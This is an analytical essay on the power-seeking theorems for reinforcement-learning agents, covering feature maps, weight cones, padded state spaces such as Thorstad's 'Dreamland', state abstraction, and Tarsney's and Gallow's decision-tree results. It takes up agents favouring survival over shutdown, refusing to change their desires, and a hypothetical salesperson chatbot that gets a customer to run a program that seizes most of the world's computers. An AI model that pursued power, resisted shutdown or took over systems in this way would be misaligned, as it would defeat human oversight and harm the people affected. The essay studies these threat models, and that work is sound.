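Copies among states don't always produce copies among feature totals. Turner gives a sufficient condition: featurizing a state and then swapping the features must give the same result as swapping the states and then featurizing. If P is the swap of states and G is the swap of features, the condition is

x(P(s)) = G(x(s)) for every state s.

In matrix form, this is FP = GF, so F(Pf) = G(Ff) for any state occupancy f. If P turns every occupancy on the left into one on the right, then G turns every feature total on the left into one on the right. The power-seeking theorems then apply to the weights just as they do to rewards on states.

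In the shape example, let P swap the triangle with the circle and the two blank squares with each other, while G swaps the triangle feature with the circle feature:

| Square | Its features | After swapping features | Square after swapping states | Features of that square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Circle | (0, 1, 0) |
| Circle | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Triangle | (1, 0, 0) |
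| Star | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | Star | (0, 0, 1) |
| Left blank | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Right blank | (0, 0, 0) |
| Right blank | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Left blank | (0, 0, 0) |
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Start | (0, 0, 0) |

The third and fifth columns agree in every row, so the condition holds. It also holds if we replace the circle with the star throughout.

The condition fails in the pixel environment when goals ignore actions. In that environment, the exchange pairs the frozen histories, which all share one feature, with surviving histories that have different features. No swap of features can reproduce this pairing, because a swap cannot map one feature to two different features.

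### Coordinates and signs

In another of Turner's gridworlds, the features are the agent's coordinates, so a goal consists of a weight a on x and a weight b on y. The agent starts at (0, 0). Going up leads to (0, 1) and no further. Going right leads to (1, 0), and from there to (2, 0) and (2, 1).

Swapping the two coordinates turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which the agent can reach by going right. The right side therefore contains a copy of the upper side, so right is at least as good as up for at least half of every orbit. For some orbits, the share is exactly half. With a = −1 and b = −2, for example, the best square on the right is worth −1 and the one above is worth −2. If we swap the weights, up is worth −1 and right is worth −2.

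Turner's condition only has to hold for the squares that belong to the smaller option, which in this example is just (0, 1). The copy therefore exists even though the condition fails at (2, 1), where swapping the coordinates gives (1, 2) but the swap of states leaves the square where it is.

In a third gridworld, the same kind of feature gives no guarantee. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If every square could have its own reward, neither side would have an advantage, because swapping each square with its opposite turns one side into the other.

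But swapping coordinates only reorders the numbers in a feature list, so it can't turn a negative number into a positive one. For example, it turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), which is not available on the right. Neither side contains a copy of the other, so the theorems don't determine which is better for most goals.

If both weights are positive, every square on the right has a positive value and every square on the left has a negative one, so the agent goes right. If both are negative, it goes left. Swapping the weights doesn't change the agent's direction in either case, so in some orbits the agent always goes right and in others it always goes left.

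When the weights have different signs, we compare the best square on each side. The best on the right is worth a + max(0, b), and the best on the left is worth −a + max(0, −b). The difference is 2a + b, so right is better exactly when 2a + b > 0. Reversing the signs of both weights reverses the sign of 2a + b, so each goal that favors right has an opposite goal that favors left. If the two goals in each pair are equally likely, the goals split evenly between right and left.

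The split changes as soon as one sign becomes more common. Suppose that each weight is positive with probability p, independently of the other weight's sign and of how large the weights are. Right is then better with probability exactly p:

- Both weights are positive with probability p², and right is always better.
- The signs differ with total probability 2p(1 − p). For any given sizes, right is better under one of the two possible arrangements of signs and worse under the other, which adds p(1 − p).

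The sum is p² + p(1 − p) = p. If 90% of weights are positive, right is better for 90% of goals, even though both sides have the same number of squares.

A preference for right in this world comes from one side having more of what the features measure, not from a preference for keeping options open, since the agent has equally many options on both sides. A designer who lists "coins" or "parcels" as a feature will usually want more of them, so giving positive and negative weights equal chances is a poor default for such goals. The same question about the signs of the weights arises for agents rewarded for resources in games such as StarCraft II and Minecraft.

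### Cones of winning weights

All of these cases fit one geometric picture. Each goal is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A feature total v is best for the weights w that satisfy

(v − v′)·w ≥ 0 for every other available total v′.

Each of these conditions holds in half of the space, on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The weights that satisfy all of them form a cone, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which total is best. Turner and Tadepalli use the same half-spaces in one of their proofs.

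With two features, the cones are wedges. In the gridworld with opposite signs, they look like this:

| Final square | Weights for which it is best | Angle of the wedge | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | b > 0 and 2a + b > 0 | 116.6° | 32.4% |
| (1, 0) | b < 0 and 2a + b > 0 | 63.4° | 17.6% |
| (−1, 0) | b > 0 and 2a + b < 0 | 63.4° | 17.6% |
| (−1, −1) | b < 0 and 2a + b < 0 | 116.6° | 32.4% |

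The two wedges on the right add up to half of all directions. The start has no wedge because its total, (0, 0), lies halfway between (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Whatever the weights, at least one of those squares is as good as the start or better, so staying at the start is never strictly best.

In the shape gridworld, the triangle, the circle and the star have cones of the same size, and going right is optimal for the goals in two of them. The remaining cone contains the goals with three negative weights. The best total for these goals is (0, 0, 0), which is available on both sides.

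The environment and the features determine the cones, but the share of goals for which an option is better also depends on how the goals are distributed among the cones. In the gridworld with opposite signs, suppose that designers mostly reward height, so that goals are spread evenly over the directions within 30° of the positive y-axis. Right is then better for about 94% of goals. Left is better for the same share if designers mostly reward depth and the goals are spread evenly within 30° of the negative y-axis.

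The choice of units matters too. Suppose the shape map records the circle as 1/2 instead of 1. The set of possible goals stays the same, because doubling the weight on circles recovers the old reward. But the swap between triangles and circles no longer produces a copy, and the guarantee falls to one half. With weights of 10, 9 and 1 in every order, right was better in four of the six cases and is now better in only three. If we start from a distribution over reward functions, changing the units changes the weights and their distribution together, so every share stays the same. The shares can change if we use orbits of weights instead, or simply assume that directions are uniform.

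This is a particular problem for learned features. Training methods often push them to be uncorrelated and equal in size. This fixes their units, but any rotation of the features also meets these requirements. Swapping two learned features may therefore not correspond to any natural change in the goal. It makes more sense to ask which directions designers or training are likely to produce.

Zero-shot training usually samples goals uniformly from all directions of the feature weights. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this makes poor use of training. They instead sum the discounted features in each of many pieces of recorded behavior and use the direction of each sum as a goal. They then fit a probability distribution to these directions and train on samples from it. On simulated walking and running tasks,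 this improved performance by 20% on average, and mixing in uniformly sampled directions generally made it worse.

The two choices put different shares of goals in each cone. Uniform sampling makes every direction as likely as its opposite, so the goals split evenly in the gridworld with opposite signs. Directions taken from recorded behavior reflect what the recorded agents did, so if 90% of the recordings go right, about 90% of the training goals will favor going right, though fitting the distribution blurs this share somewhat.

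Bendib and colleagues also show that a goal can be in an option's cone and still have little effect on training. They prove that if directions are uniform, the average variance in value between policies equals the total variance of the policies' feature totals divided by the number of features. If that total variance is 1 and there are 1,000 features, the typical spread in value between policies is about 0.03. A learning agent may not be able to tell differences this small from noise. In their experiments, agents trained on uniform directions failed almost completely on two of the three simulated robots when the number of features reached 750 or 1,000.

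## Coarse summaries and padded descriptions

In the shape gridworld, merging the blank squares raised the guaranteed share of goals that favor going right, but other merges lower it. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", a goal is a pair of weights. Swapping the weights turns any goal that favors survival into one that favors death, so every orbit with two different weights splits 1:1. Turner gives this as an example of a trivial feature map that weakens the tendency, in an environment where rewards on raw states might favor survival by 1,000:1 or more. The agent still has a thousand ways to survive, but they all have the same features, so swapping death with any of them produces the same permuted goal instead of a thousand different ones.

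### One world, many counts

The four-pixel environment can produce very different shares under the same rules. The agent dies if it flips pixel 1 first, and otherwise makes three more flips. Suppose each thing a goal can distinguish has its own weight, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

| What a goal can distinguish | Survival better | Tie | Death better |
|---|---|---|---|
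| Whether the agent is alive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Whether pixel 1 ends up black | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| How many pixels end up black | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The final screen | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| The observation history | 192/193 | 0 | 1/193 |
| The observation history and the buttons pressed | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the second row, a dead agent always finishes with pixel 1 black, while a surviving agent can finish with it black or white. In the third, death leaves one black pixel, and survival can leave none, two or four. If the number of black pixels is instead a single feature with a single weight, survival is better for every goal except indifference, because an agent that wants more black pixels can get four by surviving, and one that wants fewer can get none.

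Adding detail does not always raise the share of goals for which survival is best, as the last row shows. If there are m surviving outcomes and k deadly ones, each with its own weight, that share is m/(m + k), so splitting outcomes on either side raises that side's share. It would be strange, but mathematically allowed, to merge all the surviving histories into one and keep the 64 sequences of buttons that a dead agent can press. Survival would then be best for only 1/65 of goals, or about 1.5%.

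Splitting an outcome into several makes it best for more goals only if the agent can choose among them. In the Pac-Man example with three endings, death is best for a third of goals if utilities are uniform. Suppose the game-over screen can be red or blue. If the player chooses the color, there are two deaths and two fruits, and death is best for half of goals. If the game picks the color with a coin flip, the player still has only one way to die, and its utility is the average of the two colors' utilities. An average is less likely to be extreme than a single utility, so death is best for only 7/24 of goals (about 29%).

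### Who decides what the states are

The LessWrong user ofer objected that the power-seeking theorems depend on such choices. Suppose a student has a blog that nobody reads and uses it to record every action they take. If the model includes the blog in its states, the blog works like the strip that recorded every press in the pixel environment, and every state has the same POWER.

Turner replied in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* that the person doing the analysis does not choose the states. A real agent receives observations in one encoding, such as camera images or game screens, and sends its actions in another. These encodings and the dynamics of the task together determine the decision process. Turner therefore considers it factually false that being eaten by the red ghost is 5 googolplex different endings (a googolplex is 1 followed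 by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). He accepts that if the encoding did work that way, an agent following an optimal policy would tend to die immediately.

One commenter answered that this only moves the choice to the encoding. Pac-Man could be encoded with just three states (the start, being eaten, and living happily ever after), and most goals would then no longer favor avoiding the ghost. The commenter expected the need for good performance to rule out encodings this coarse, and the need for simplicity to rule out the blog. The encodings in between would probably give similar results. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding. To make a prediction, he would consider each encoding that designers might supply, choose a distribution over goals for each, and apply the theorems. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim that it does.

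Turner is right that we can't invent states that the agent's encoding doesn't contain. But the encoding only limits what a goal can distinguish, and most goals will distinguish much less. An agent that sees complete four-pixel screens can still have a goal that depends only on pixel 1. The first four rows of the table are all compatible with that encoding, yet the share of goals for which survival is strictly better ranges from 1/2 to 8/9. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the distribution over goals.

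On AXRP, Filan raised the same problem about a method that uses a sample of possible goals to limit an agent's side effects. A gas has a temperature and a pressure, and each of its molecules has a position, but people care much more about side effects on the temperature than on single molecules. Turner suggested using goals in the same format as the agent's actual task, which probably divides the world into objects. This is a sensible way to choose features, but it relies on knowing what designers want from the agent.

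### Dreamland

Thorstad uses padding to argue against the theorems. He takes the junction with the two rooms and replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within it, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Three states are enough for Dreamland if the agent can also stay in any of them. The state where the agent enters corresponds to the right hall, and the other two correspond to the positions in the right room. Swapping the states in each pair turns every occupancy on the right into one available in Dreamland. By proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland then tends to be optimal compared with going right, at every discount rate. The same argument works for going left.

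Under average reward, with independent uniform rewards, the single shutdown state was best for about 24% of goals. A Dreamland with three states is best for 49%, and one with 100 states is best for 97%. Dreamland also has high POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. Dreamland nearly meets this condition, because only the junction and the rooms are out of reach. With 100 states, its POWER is 100/101, compared with 2/3 for either position in the right room, even though an agent in Dreamland can only count sheep.

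Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Defenders of the theorems can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat is easy to remove, because we could teach agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them similarly. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If replacing the shutdown state with a huge network of states has little effect on behavior, then we can't infer much about behavior from shutdown being only one state in the model.

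Turner had in effect already accepted the first option when he discussed the 5 googolplex endings. This concedes less than Thorstad suggests, because learning about Dreamland does not make an agent care about it. The 97% figure is for goals that give every Dreamland state its own independent reward. If an agent only wants to deliver parcels, all of these states have the same value to it. If they all have the value that shutdown had before, Dreamland is best for 24% of goals, no matter how many states it contains.

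To use Dreamland as a safety measure, designers would have to give their agents strong and varied preferences about counting sheep. The agents would then go straight to Dreamland and do no work. Designers could keep Dreamland closed until they wanted an agent to stop, but then the agent would have a reason to misbehave until they opened it.

To check the second option numerically, suppose that nine tenths of each Dreamland state's reward is common to all of them and one tenth varies independently, with both parts based on uniform draws between 0 and 1. Dreamland is then best for only about 26% of goals, even with infinitely many states. If the two parts have equal weight, the limit is about 45%. Valuing the states similarly therefore cancels most of the effect of padding.

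This reply still counts goals, but it counts Dreamland as roughly one outcome. Thorstad is right that the state graph cannot justify this. The theorem holds for any feature map with the required copies, so a defender has to argue separately for a map that merges the sheep and keeps the positions in the rooms distinct. One possible argument is that people usually want AI systems to affect the outside world, which is the same whichever sheep the agent is counting. That argument works only if the rooms contain things people care about. If the two positions in a room differ only in ways nobody would build a goal around, they should be merged too.

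### A world made of text

In the comments on Turner's post, ofer described a salesperson chatbot, a case where the count is even further from intuition. The state is all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written, including anything the chatbot writes after the customer closes the browser window. Every message leads to a new state with as many possible continuations as any other, so the graph is a regular tree. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed that this world has no convergent instrumental goals.

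ofer then made the state much richer, so that it recorded the location of every atom in an Earth-like world. The agent itself is outside this world, and its text simply appears somewhere in it at each step. An agent rewarded for customers' payments might find a message that gets the customer to run a program, which takes over most of the world's computers and stops anyone from interfering. ofer thought that the usual arguments for instrumental convergence should apply here.

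Turner disagreed and gave what he called a knock-down argument. If every sequence of messages leads to its own state, the graph is the same tree as before, and describing its states in terms of atoms can't change what most goals favor. Otherwise, optimal agents would also tend to take over the world in an environment that consists only of strings, which is absurd.

A small version shows what each of them gets right. Suppose the chatbot sends three messages, each either A or B. If the first is B, an insult, the customer leaves without buying anything. If it is A, the other two messages determine which of four products the customer buys. The table assumes independent uniform rewards for the final outcomes and a discount rate close to 1.

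| What a goal can depend on | Outcomes after A | Outcomes after B | Share of goals favoring A | POWER after A | POWER after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| The transcript and the purchase | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Only the purchase | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 |

Adding the purchase to the description has no effect if the transcript is still there, because each transcript already leads to only one purchase outcome. In this example, the tendency to keep the customer appears only when goals ignore the transcript, because ignoring it merges the four conversations that end in no sale. The tendency could also appear if the customer's reaction limited what the chatbot can do. Turner noted that the tree is no longer regular if the agent can be shut down for saying strange things.

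Turner's argument is therefore correct for goals that can reward any state. But ofer was asking about one goal, the total amount customers pay, and said that simple reward functions should get more weight than a uniform draw gives them. A random draw would almost never produce that goal, but a designer would choose it, and the same is true of goals that ignore actions. Whether it favors taking over computers depends on how the messages affect people, which can't be learned by counting all transcripts.

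### The partition problem

Philosophers have long known of a similar problem with the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the example of a book whose color you know nothing about. It is either red or not red, so the probability that it is red seems to be 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probability that it is black is 1/2, and so is the probability that it is blue. These can't all be right, because they add up to more than 1.

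Counting goals applies the same principle to the question of which outcome an agent values most. If the Pac-Man endings are listed as death, cherry and apple, the probability that the agent values death most is 1/3. If cherry and apple are combined as fruit, it is 1/2. Tarsney's symmetric distributions have this problem too, since they treat all the outcomes on a list alike, and the results depend on how someone chose to list them.

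Always using the finest division doesn't help, because it would include every button a dead agent presses in the pixel environment and every sheep in Dreamland. A better rule would merge two states whenever the difference between them doesn't matter.

### What state abstraction can settle

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied rules of this kind under the name of state abstraction. An agent that drives a car should keep track of traffic lights but can ignore the leaves on nearby trees, to use an example from Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. The strictest common rule is bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, a grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

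- r(s, a) = r(s′, a), so the immediate reward is the same;
- P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C, so the chance of moving into each group is the same.

Leaving every state in its own group always meets these conditions, as Freed and colleagues point out for histories. The useful grouping is the coarsest one that meets them, and an agent can plan with it without losing anything.

Bisimulation gives a clear answer about Dreamland if we know the goal. If the goal gives all Dreamland states the same reward, they form a single group that the agent can never leave, which is the original shutdown state. If the goal rewards even numbers of sheep but not odd ones, there are two groups. The rooms can also collapse into one group. If the goal rewards only shutdown, this group includes every hall and position, because the agent can only get zero reward from any of them.

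The grouping therefore changes with the goal, so we cannot use it to count goals. We need a list of outcomes before we can count the goals that assign values to them, but bisimulation gives us such a list only after we have chosen a goal.

Homomorphisms of decision processes are more flexible, because they can also match different actions, such as going left in one corridor and going right in its mirror image. But *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) explains that the symmetries these homomorphisms use must leave both the transitions and the rewards unchanged. The swaps in the power-seeking theorems only have to match the options, and they are informative because they change the rewards. If a swap between two options leaves a goal's rewards unchanged, the options are equally good under that goal.

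Dropping the reward condition makes bisimulation far too coarse. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that if the reward is zero in every state the agent encounters, merging them all into one state is a valid bisimulation. The paper also tests a bisimulation-based learning method on a "combination lock", where the agent must find a long sequence of correct actions and gets almost no reward before the end. That method failed at every length tested, from 5 steps to 40, while the paper's own method, which doesn't need rewards to learn its states, succeeded at all of them.

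According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), early work on bisimulation for probabilistic systems left out rewards, and Givan and colleagues added them later. Without rewards, the rule can still separate states that differ in which actions are possible. Suppose a dead pixel agent can't press any buttons and a surviving one can keep pressing all four forever. Then all the surviving screens belong to one group and death belongs to another. This is the alive-or-dead map, under which goals split evenly.

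Another approach is to keep only what the agent can control. The method in the combination-lock experiment does this, and so does AC-State, which learns to infer an agent's actions from what it sees before and after them. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists the conditions under which AC-State provably works, including that the controllable part of the world is finite and deterministic and that the noise does not depend on the agent's actions. Such a method would ignore the leaves, but it would keep the unread blog and every state of Dreamland, because the agent controls them. Padding affects the count only when the agent can choose among the extra states, so this approach keeps exactly the padding that distorts the count.

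Other methods learn groups without rewards but leave the level of detail to the designer. In *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a temperature parameter sets the number of abstract states. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) states that approaches to state abstraction differ mainly in which information they treat as important.

Exact rules also handle near-matches badly. If a tenth of each Dreamland state's reward varies independently, bisimulation keeps all the states apart, even though together they behave almost like one state. Researchers have developed bisimulation metrics for such cases, which measure how different two states are, but someone still has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

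Bisimulation becomes useful for counting goals once we have chosen the features. We can replace the first condition with x(s) = x(s′), so that two states in a group must have the same features. They then have the same reward under every goal w·x, so the grouping is valid for all weights. At the junction, suppose the features record only whether the agent is in the left room, in the right room or switched off, with each hall counted as part of its room. The coarsest grouping then has one group for each of these and one for the junction. With independent weights and average reward, switching off is best for a third of goals. If everything in Dreamland counts as "switched off", the answer is still a third, however many states Dreamland has.

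## Goals over final outcomes in decision trees

The arguments about padding depend on how a model divides the world into states. Tarsney and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), use neither states nor discounting. In their models, an agent follows a path through a decision tree. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, and the branches at each chance node have fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome, and a goal assigns a utility to each outcome.

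Tarsney prefers decision trees because the reinforcement learning theorems assume that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards, which is already a substantial claim about their goals. An outcome can be a final screen, a complete history or a single fact. Choosing a feature map here means deciding which outcomes count as different.

A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node, and may randomize. Each strategy gives every outcome o a probability p(o), and these probabilities together are called a lottery. The value of a lottery is Σ p(o) u(o), which is the earlier formula f·r with a lottery in place of the state occupancy. The value of a position in the tree is the value of the best lottery available from it.

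### Random goals and three strengths of convergence

Tarsney assumes the distribution over utilities meets the three conditions from the first section: it is symmetric, rules nothing out, and almost never produces complete indifference. A random agent gets its utilities from such a distribution, maximizes expected utility, and chooses at random between equally good options.

Suppose that some definition of power ranks position X above position Y, and a random agent has to choose between them. Tarsney calls the ranking

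- weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose X as Y;
- strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose X;
- absolutely convergent if it chooses X with probability 1.

"Always" covers every pair that the definition ranks and every distribution that meets the three conditions.

### The same options and more

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. On his simplest definition, X gives more power than Y if X offers every lottery that Y offers and at least one more.

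No goal can then make Y better, because Y's best lottery is also available from X. To show that inclusion is strictly convergent, Tarsney also needs goals that make X strictly better. The agent can randomize between strategies, so the lotteries available from Y form a convex set, without dents or holes. A flat boundary therefore separates this set from any extra lottery in X. The direction perpendicular to the boundary gives utilities under which the extra lottery has higher expected utility than every lottery in Y. This remains true after small changes to the utilities, so these goals have positive probability. But inclusion is not absolutely convergent, because an agent whose favorite lottery is available from both positions is indifferent between them.

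Interiority is more demanding because it requires the lotteries of Y to lie strictly inside those of X, so that a small shift of probability between outcomes in any lottery of Y gives a lottery still available from X. An agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can improve on its best lottery in Y by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so every such agent prefers X. Interiority is therefore absolutely convergent. Money or computing power might give an agent this kind of advantage, if it raises the chance of success at any task.

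Survival fits the inclusion definition if a living agent can do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. Free information also fits, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, so learning never removes a lottery.

Gallow warns that such results can be too easy to obtain. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is valuable in the same sense as free birthday candles, whose value gives no reason to expect superintelligent machines to carry them. Tarsney replies that his results, although elementary, also imply that agents will make sacrifices for power. If X ranks above Y by interiority, any agent with a preference between outcomes will accept some small risk of an outcome it dislikes for a chance to reach X instead of Y. He concedes that real choices almost always close off some possibilities, so inclusion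 and interiority will rarely rank an agent's actual options.

### Inclusion after relabelling

To compare more options, Tarsney also considers permuted inclusion, which requires only that some relabelling of the outcomes turns every lottery available from Y into one available from X. This is close to the "contains a copy" condition in the power-seeking theorems. The idea is that an agent's power should not depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about.

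His argument that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent relies on symmetry. A random agent should be equally likely to prefer Y's lotteries or their relabelled copies in X, and any other lotteries in X can only make X more attractive.

The argument works if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, as Turner and colleagues require. It can fail if any relabelling is allowed, as in Tarsney's version. Suppose Y gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while X gives them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Moving each label one place along turns Y into X. If an agent gives utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third, Y is better when the 0 falls on the second or third outcome, and X is better only when it falls on the first. Under a symmetric distribution in which nearly all goals are close to this type, Y is therefore better for almost twice as many goals as X, even though X and Y are supposed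 to confer equal power. Allowing only swaps in pairs fixes this, and such swaps are enough for Tarsney's own examples.

Even with that restriction, permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent. Tarsney shows this with a choice between going up and going down:

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

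Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the only lottery available by going up into the first of the two available by going down, so going down offers a copy of what going up offers, plus another lottery. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is equally likely to go up or down. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down even without it.

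Tarsney restores strict convergence by requiring the relabelled copy of Y to lie strictly inside the larger set, X. Under some goals, Y is then barely better than its copy, while X is better than both because it extends beyond the copy in every direction. These goals make the overall comparison favour X.

The result still does not hold for every goal. For example, Y might give outcome 1 with probability 80% and the other two with 10% each. From X, the agent can choose outcome 2 for certain, a 30% chance of outcome 1 with outcome 2 otherwise, or a 30% chance of outcome 3 with outcome 2 otherwise. Mixing these three options equally gives 10%, 80% and 10%, which is a copy of Y with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and it lies strictly inside the set of mixtures available from X. But an agent that values only outcome 1 still picks Y, where its chance of that outcome is 80% instead of at most 30%.

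### Choices that power cannot rank

All of these definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking that covers every pair of decision trees can be even weakly convergent.

His proof compares removing one outcome with boosting one. With three outcomes, the agent can either rule out one of them and get the other two with equal probability, or raise one of them to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. It removes its least favorite or boosts its favorite. The best choice depends on how much it likes the outcome in the middle:

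| Utilities of the best, middle and worst outcomes | Value of removing the worst | Value of boosting the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Removal is better when the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst outcome's to the best's. Both options treat all outcomes alike, so reshuffling the utilities doesn't change which option is better, and all the utility functions in an orbit favor the same one. Symmetry therefore can't show which option most agents prefer. A distribution in which most agents like nearly every outcome can make removal the almost certain choice, and one in which most agents are hard to please can do the same for boosting.

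A numerical measure of power doesn't avoid the problem. Tarsney considers the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. By that measure, removal scores 0.69 and boosting 0.65, but the hard-to-please agents still choose boosting. A prediction needs further assumptions about the goals. For example, if utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, the middle utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so removal is better for two thirds of goals.

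### When near-absolute power is within reach

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, because absolute power makes every possible lottery over outcomes available. Perfect control is probably impossible, but a position's value changes smoothly with the lotteries available from it, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

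A small calculation shows how strong this attraction can be. An agent faces three outcomes with equal chances and no influence over them. It can instead make a bid for absolute power, but if the bid fails, it gets the worst outcome. If the outcomes are worth 1, m and 0 to the agent, doing nothing is worth (1 + m)/3. A bid that fails with probability p is worth 1 − p, so the agent prefers it if

p < (2 − m)/3.

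Every agent with distinct utilities would therefore accept a failure rate of one third, and some would accept nearly two thirds. But an agent that already has a 99% chance of its favorite outcome, and otherwise gets its worst, would accept only a failure rate below 1%.

Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be much less informative about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for total control, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out things such as a quiet private life.

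### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what we should expect from a superintelligent agent called Sia if we know nothing about its desires. Each outcome is a "world", which covers all of history, and Sia's desires give each world a number. Gallow calls these desires randomly sampled if

- every world has the same expected value μ;
- each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above μ as below it;
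- the values of different worlds are independent.

Tarsney assumes neither independence nor this balance around the average, which excludes populations made up mostly of easy-to-please or hard-to-please agents.

In a single decision, any two acts with different expected consequences are then equally likely to be the better one. If an agent's desires make act A better than act B, reflecting the value of every world around μ makes B better than A. For example, a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. The reflected desires are just as likely as the original ones.

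With three or more acts, an act can tie every rival pairwise and still be more likely than they are to be the best. To see how, suppose that the values of the worlds follow independent normal distributions with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. If act A leads to world W with probability P(W), the standard deviation of its expected utility across possible desires is

σ √(Σ P(W)²).

The sum under the root is 1 for an act whose result is certain, and it falls as the result becomes less certain. Assuming that no two acts can lead to the same world, the table compares an act with a certain result, a coin flip between two worlds, and an act that is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds.

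| Act | Sum of squared probabilities | Standard deviation | Chance of being the best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain world | 1 | σ | 38% |
| Two equally likely worlds | 1/2 | 0.71σ | 33% |
| Four equally likely worlds | 1/4 | 0.50σ | 29% |

One of Gallow's illustrations has the same percentages. Uncertain acts are at a disadvantage for the same reason that the coin flip between a red and a blue game-over screen made death less attractive. But Gallow proves that this bias is limited. With n available acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, or 25% with three.

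### Two rounds of Russian roulette

The bias against chance applies to whole plans, but people usually want to predict an agent's next move. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again.

Suppose the game stops after two rounds. There are five possible worlds: the agent takes the safe option immediately, dies in round one, stops after surviving round one, dies in round two, or survives both rounds. If the agent's values for these worlds are independent and normal, as above, its three plans compare as follows:

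| Plan | Chance of death | Sum of squared probabilities | Chance of being the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 0 | 1 | 36% |
| Play once, then stop | 1/6 | 0.72 | 33% |
| Play twice | 11/36 | 0.53 | 31% |

The safe option is the most likely of the three plans because it leaves the least to chance. But the other two plans both begin with roulette, so the agent plays in round one with probability 64%, compared with 50% if only one round were available. Having a further choice to make later makes the agent more likely to take an option that may kill it, which is why Gallow distinguishes a bias toward having more choices later from a bias toward self-preservation.

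Gallow considers two ways of choosing in such a tree. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its first move accordingly. Both make the same first move in this game, although Gallow writes that a sophisticated agent would take the safe option more often than a resolute one. The agent's desires don't change and nobody has predicted its choices, so the plan that is best at the start remains best if the agent survives.

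The 64% figure also depends on a feature map that lets the agent value being alive after one round very differently from being alive after none. If the agent's goals can depend only on whether it ends up alive, the safe option is best for half of goals and playing twice is best for the other half.

### Whether outcomes record the choice

Another of Gallow's decision problems shows the difference between literal inclusion and inclusion after relabelling. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose prize a or prize b, or change its desires, in which case the new desires will make it choose a. It judges both options by its present desires, and the outcomes' values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

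| What an outcome records | Keeping is better | Tie | Changing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prize | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The prize, and whether the agent changed its desires | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In the first row, keeping its desires gives the agent a and b, while changing them gives it only a. The options after changing are literally a subset of the options after keeping, so changing is never better. This holds without assuming anything about how likely different goals are, so it applies equally to one known goal or to whatever set of goals training can produce.

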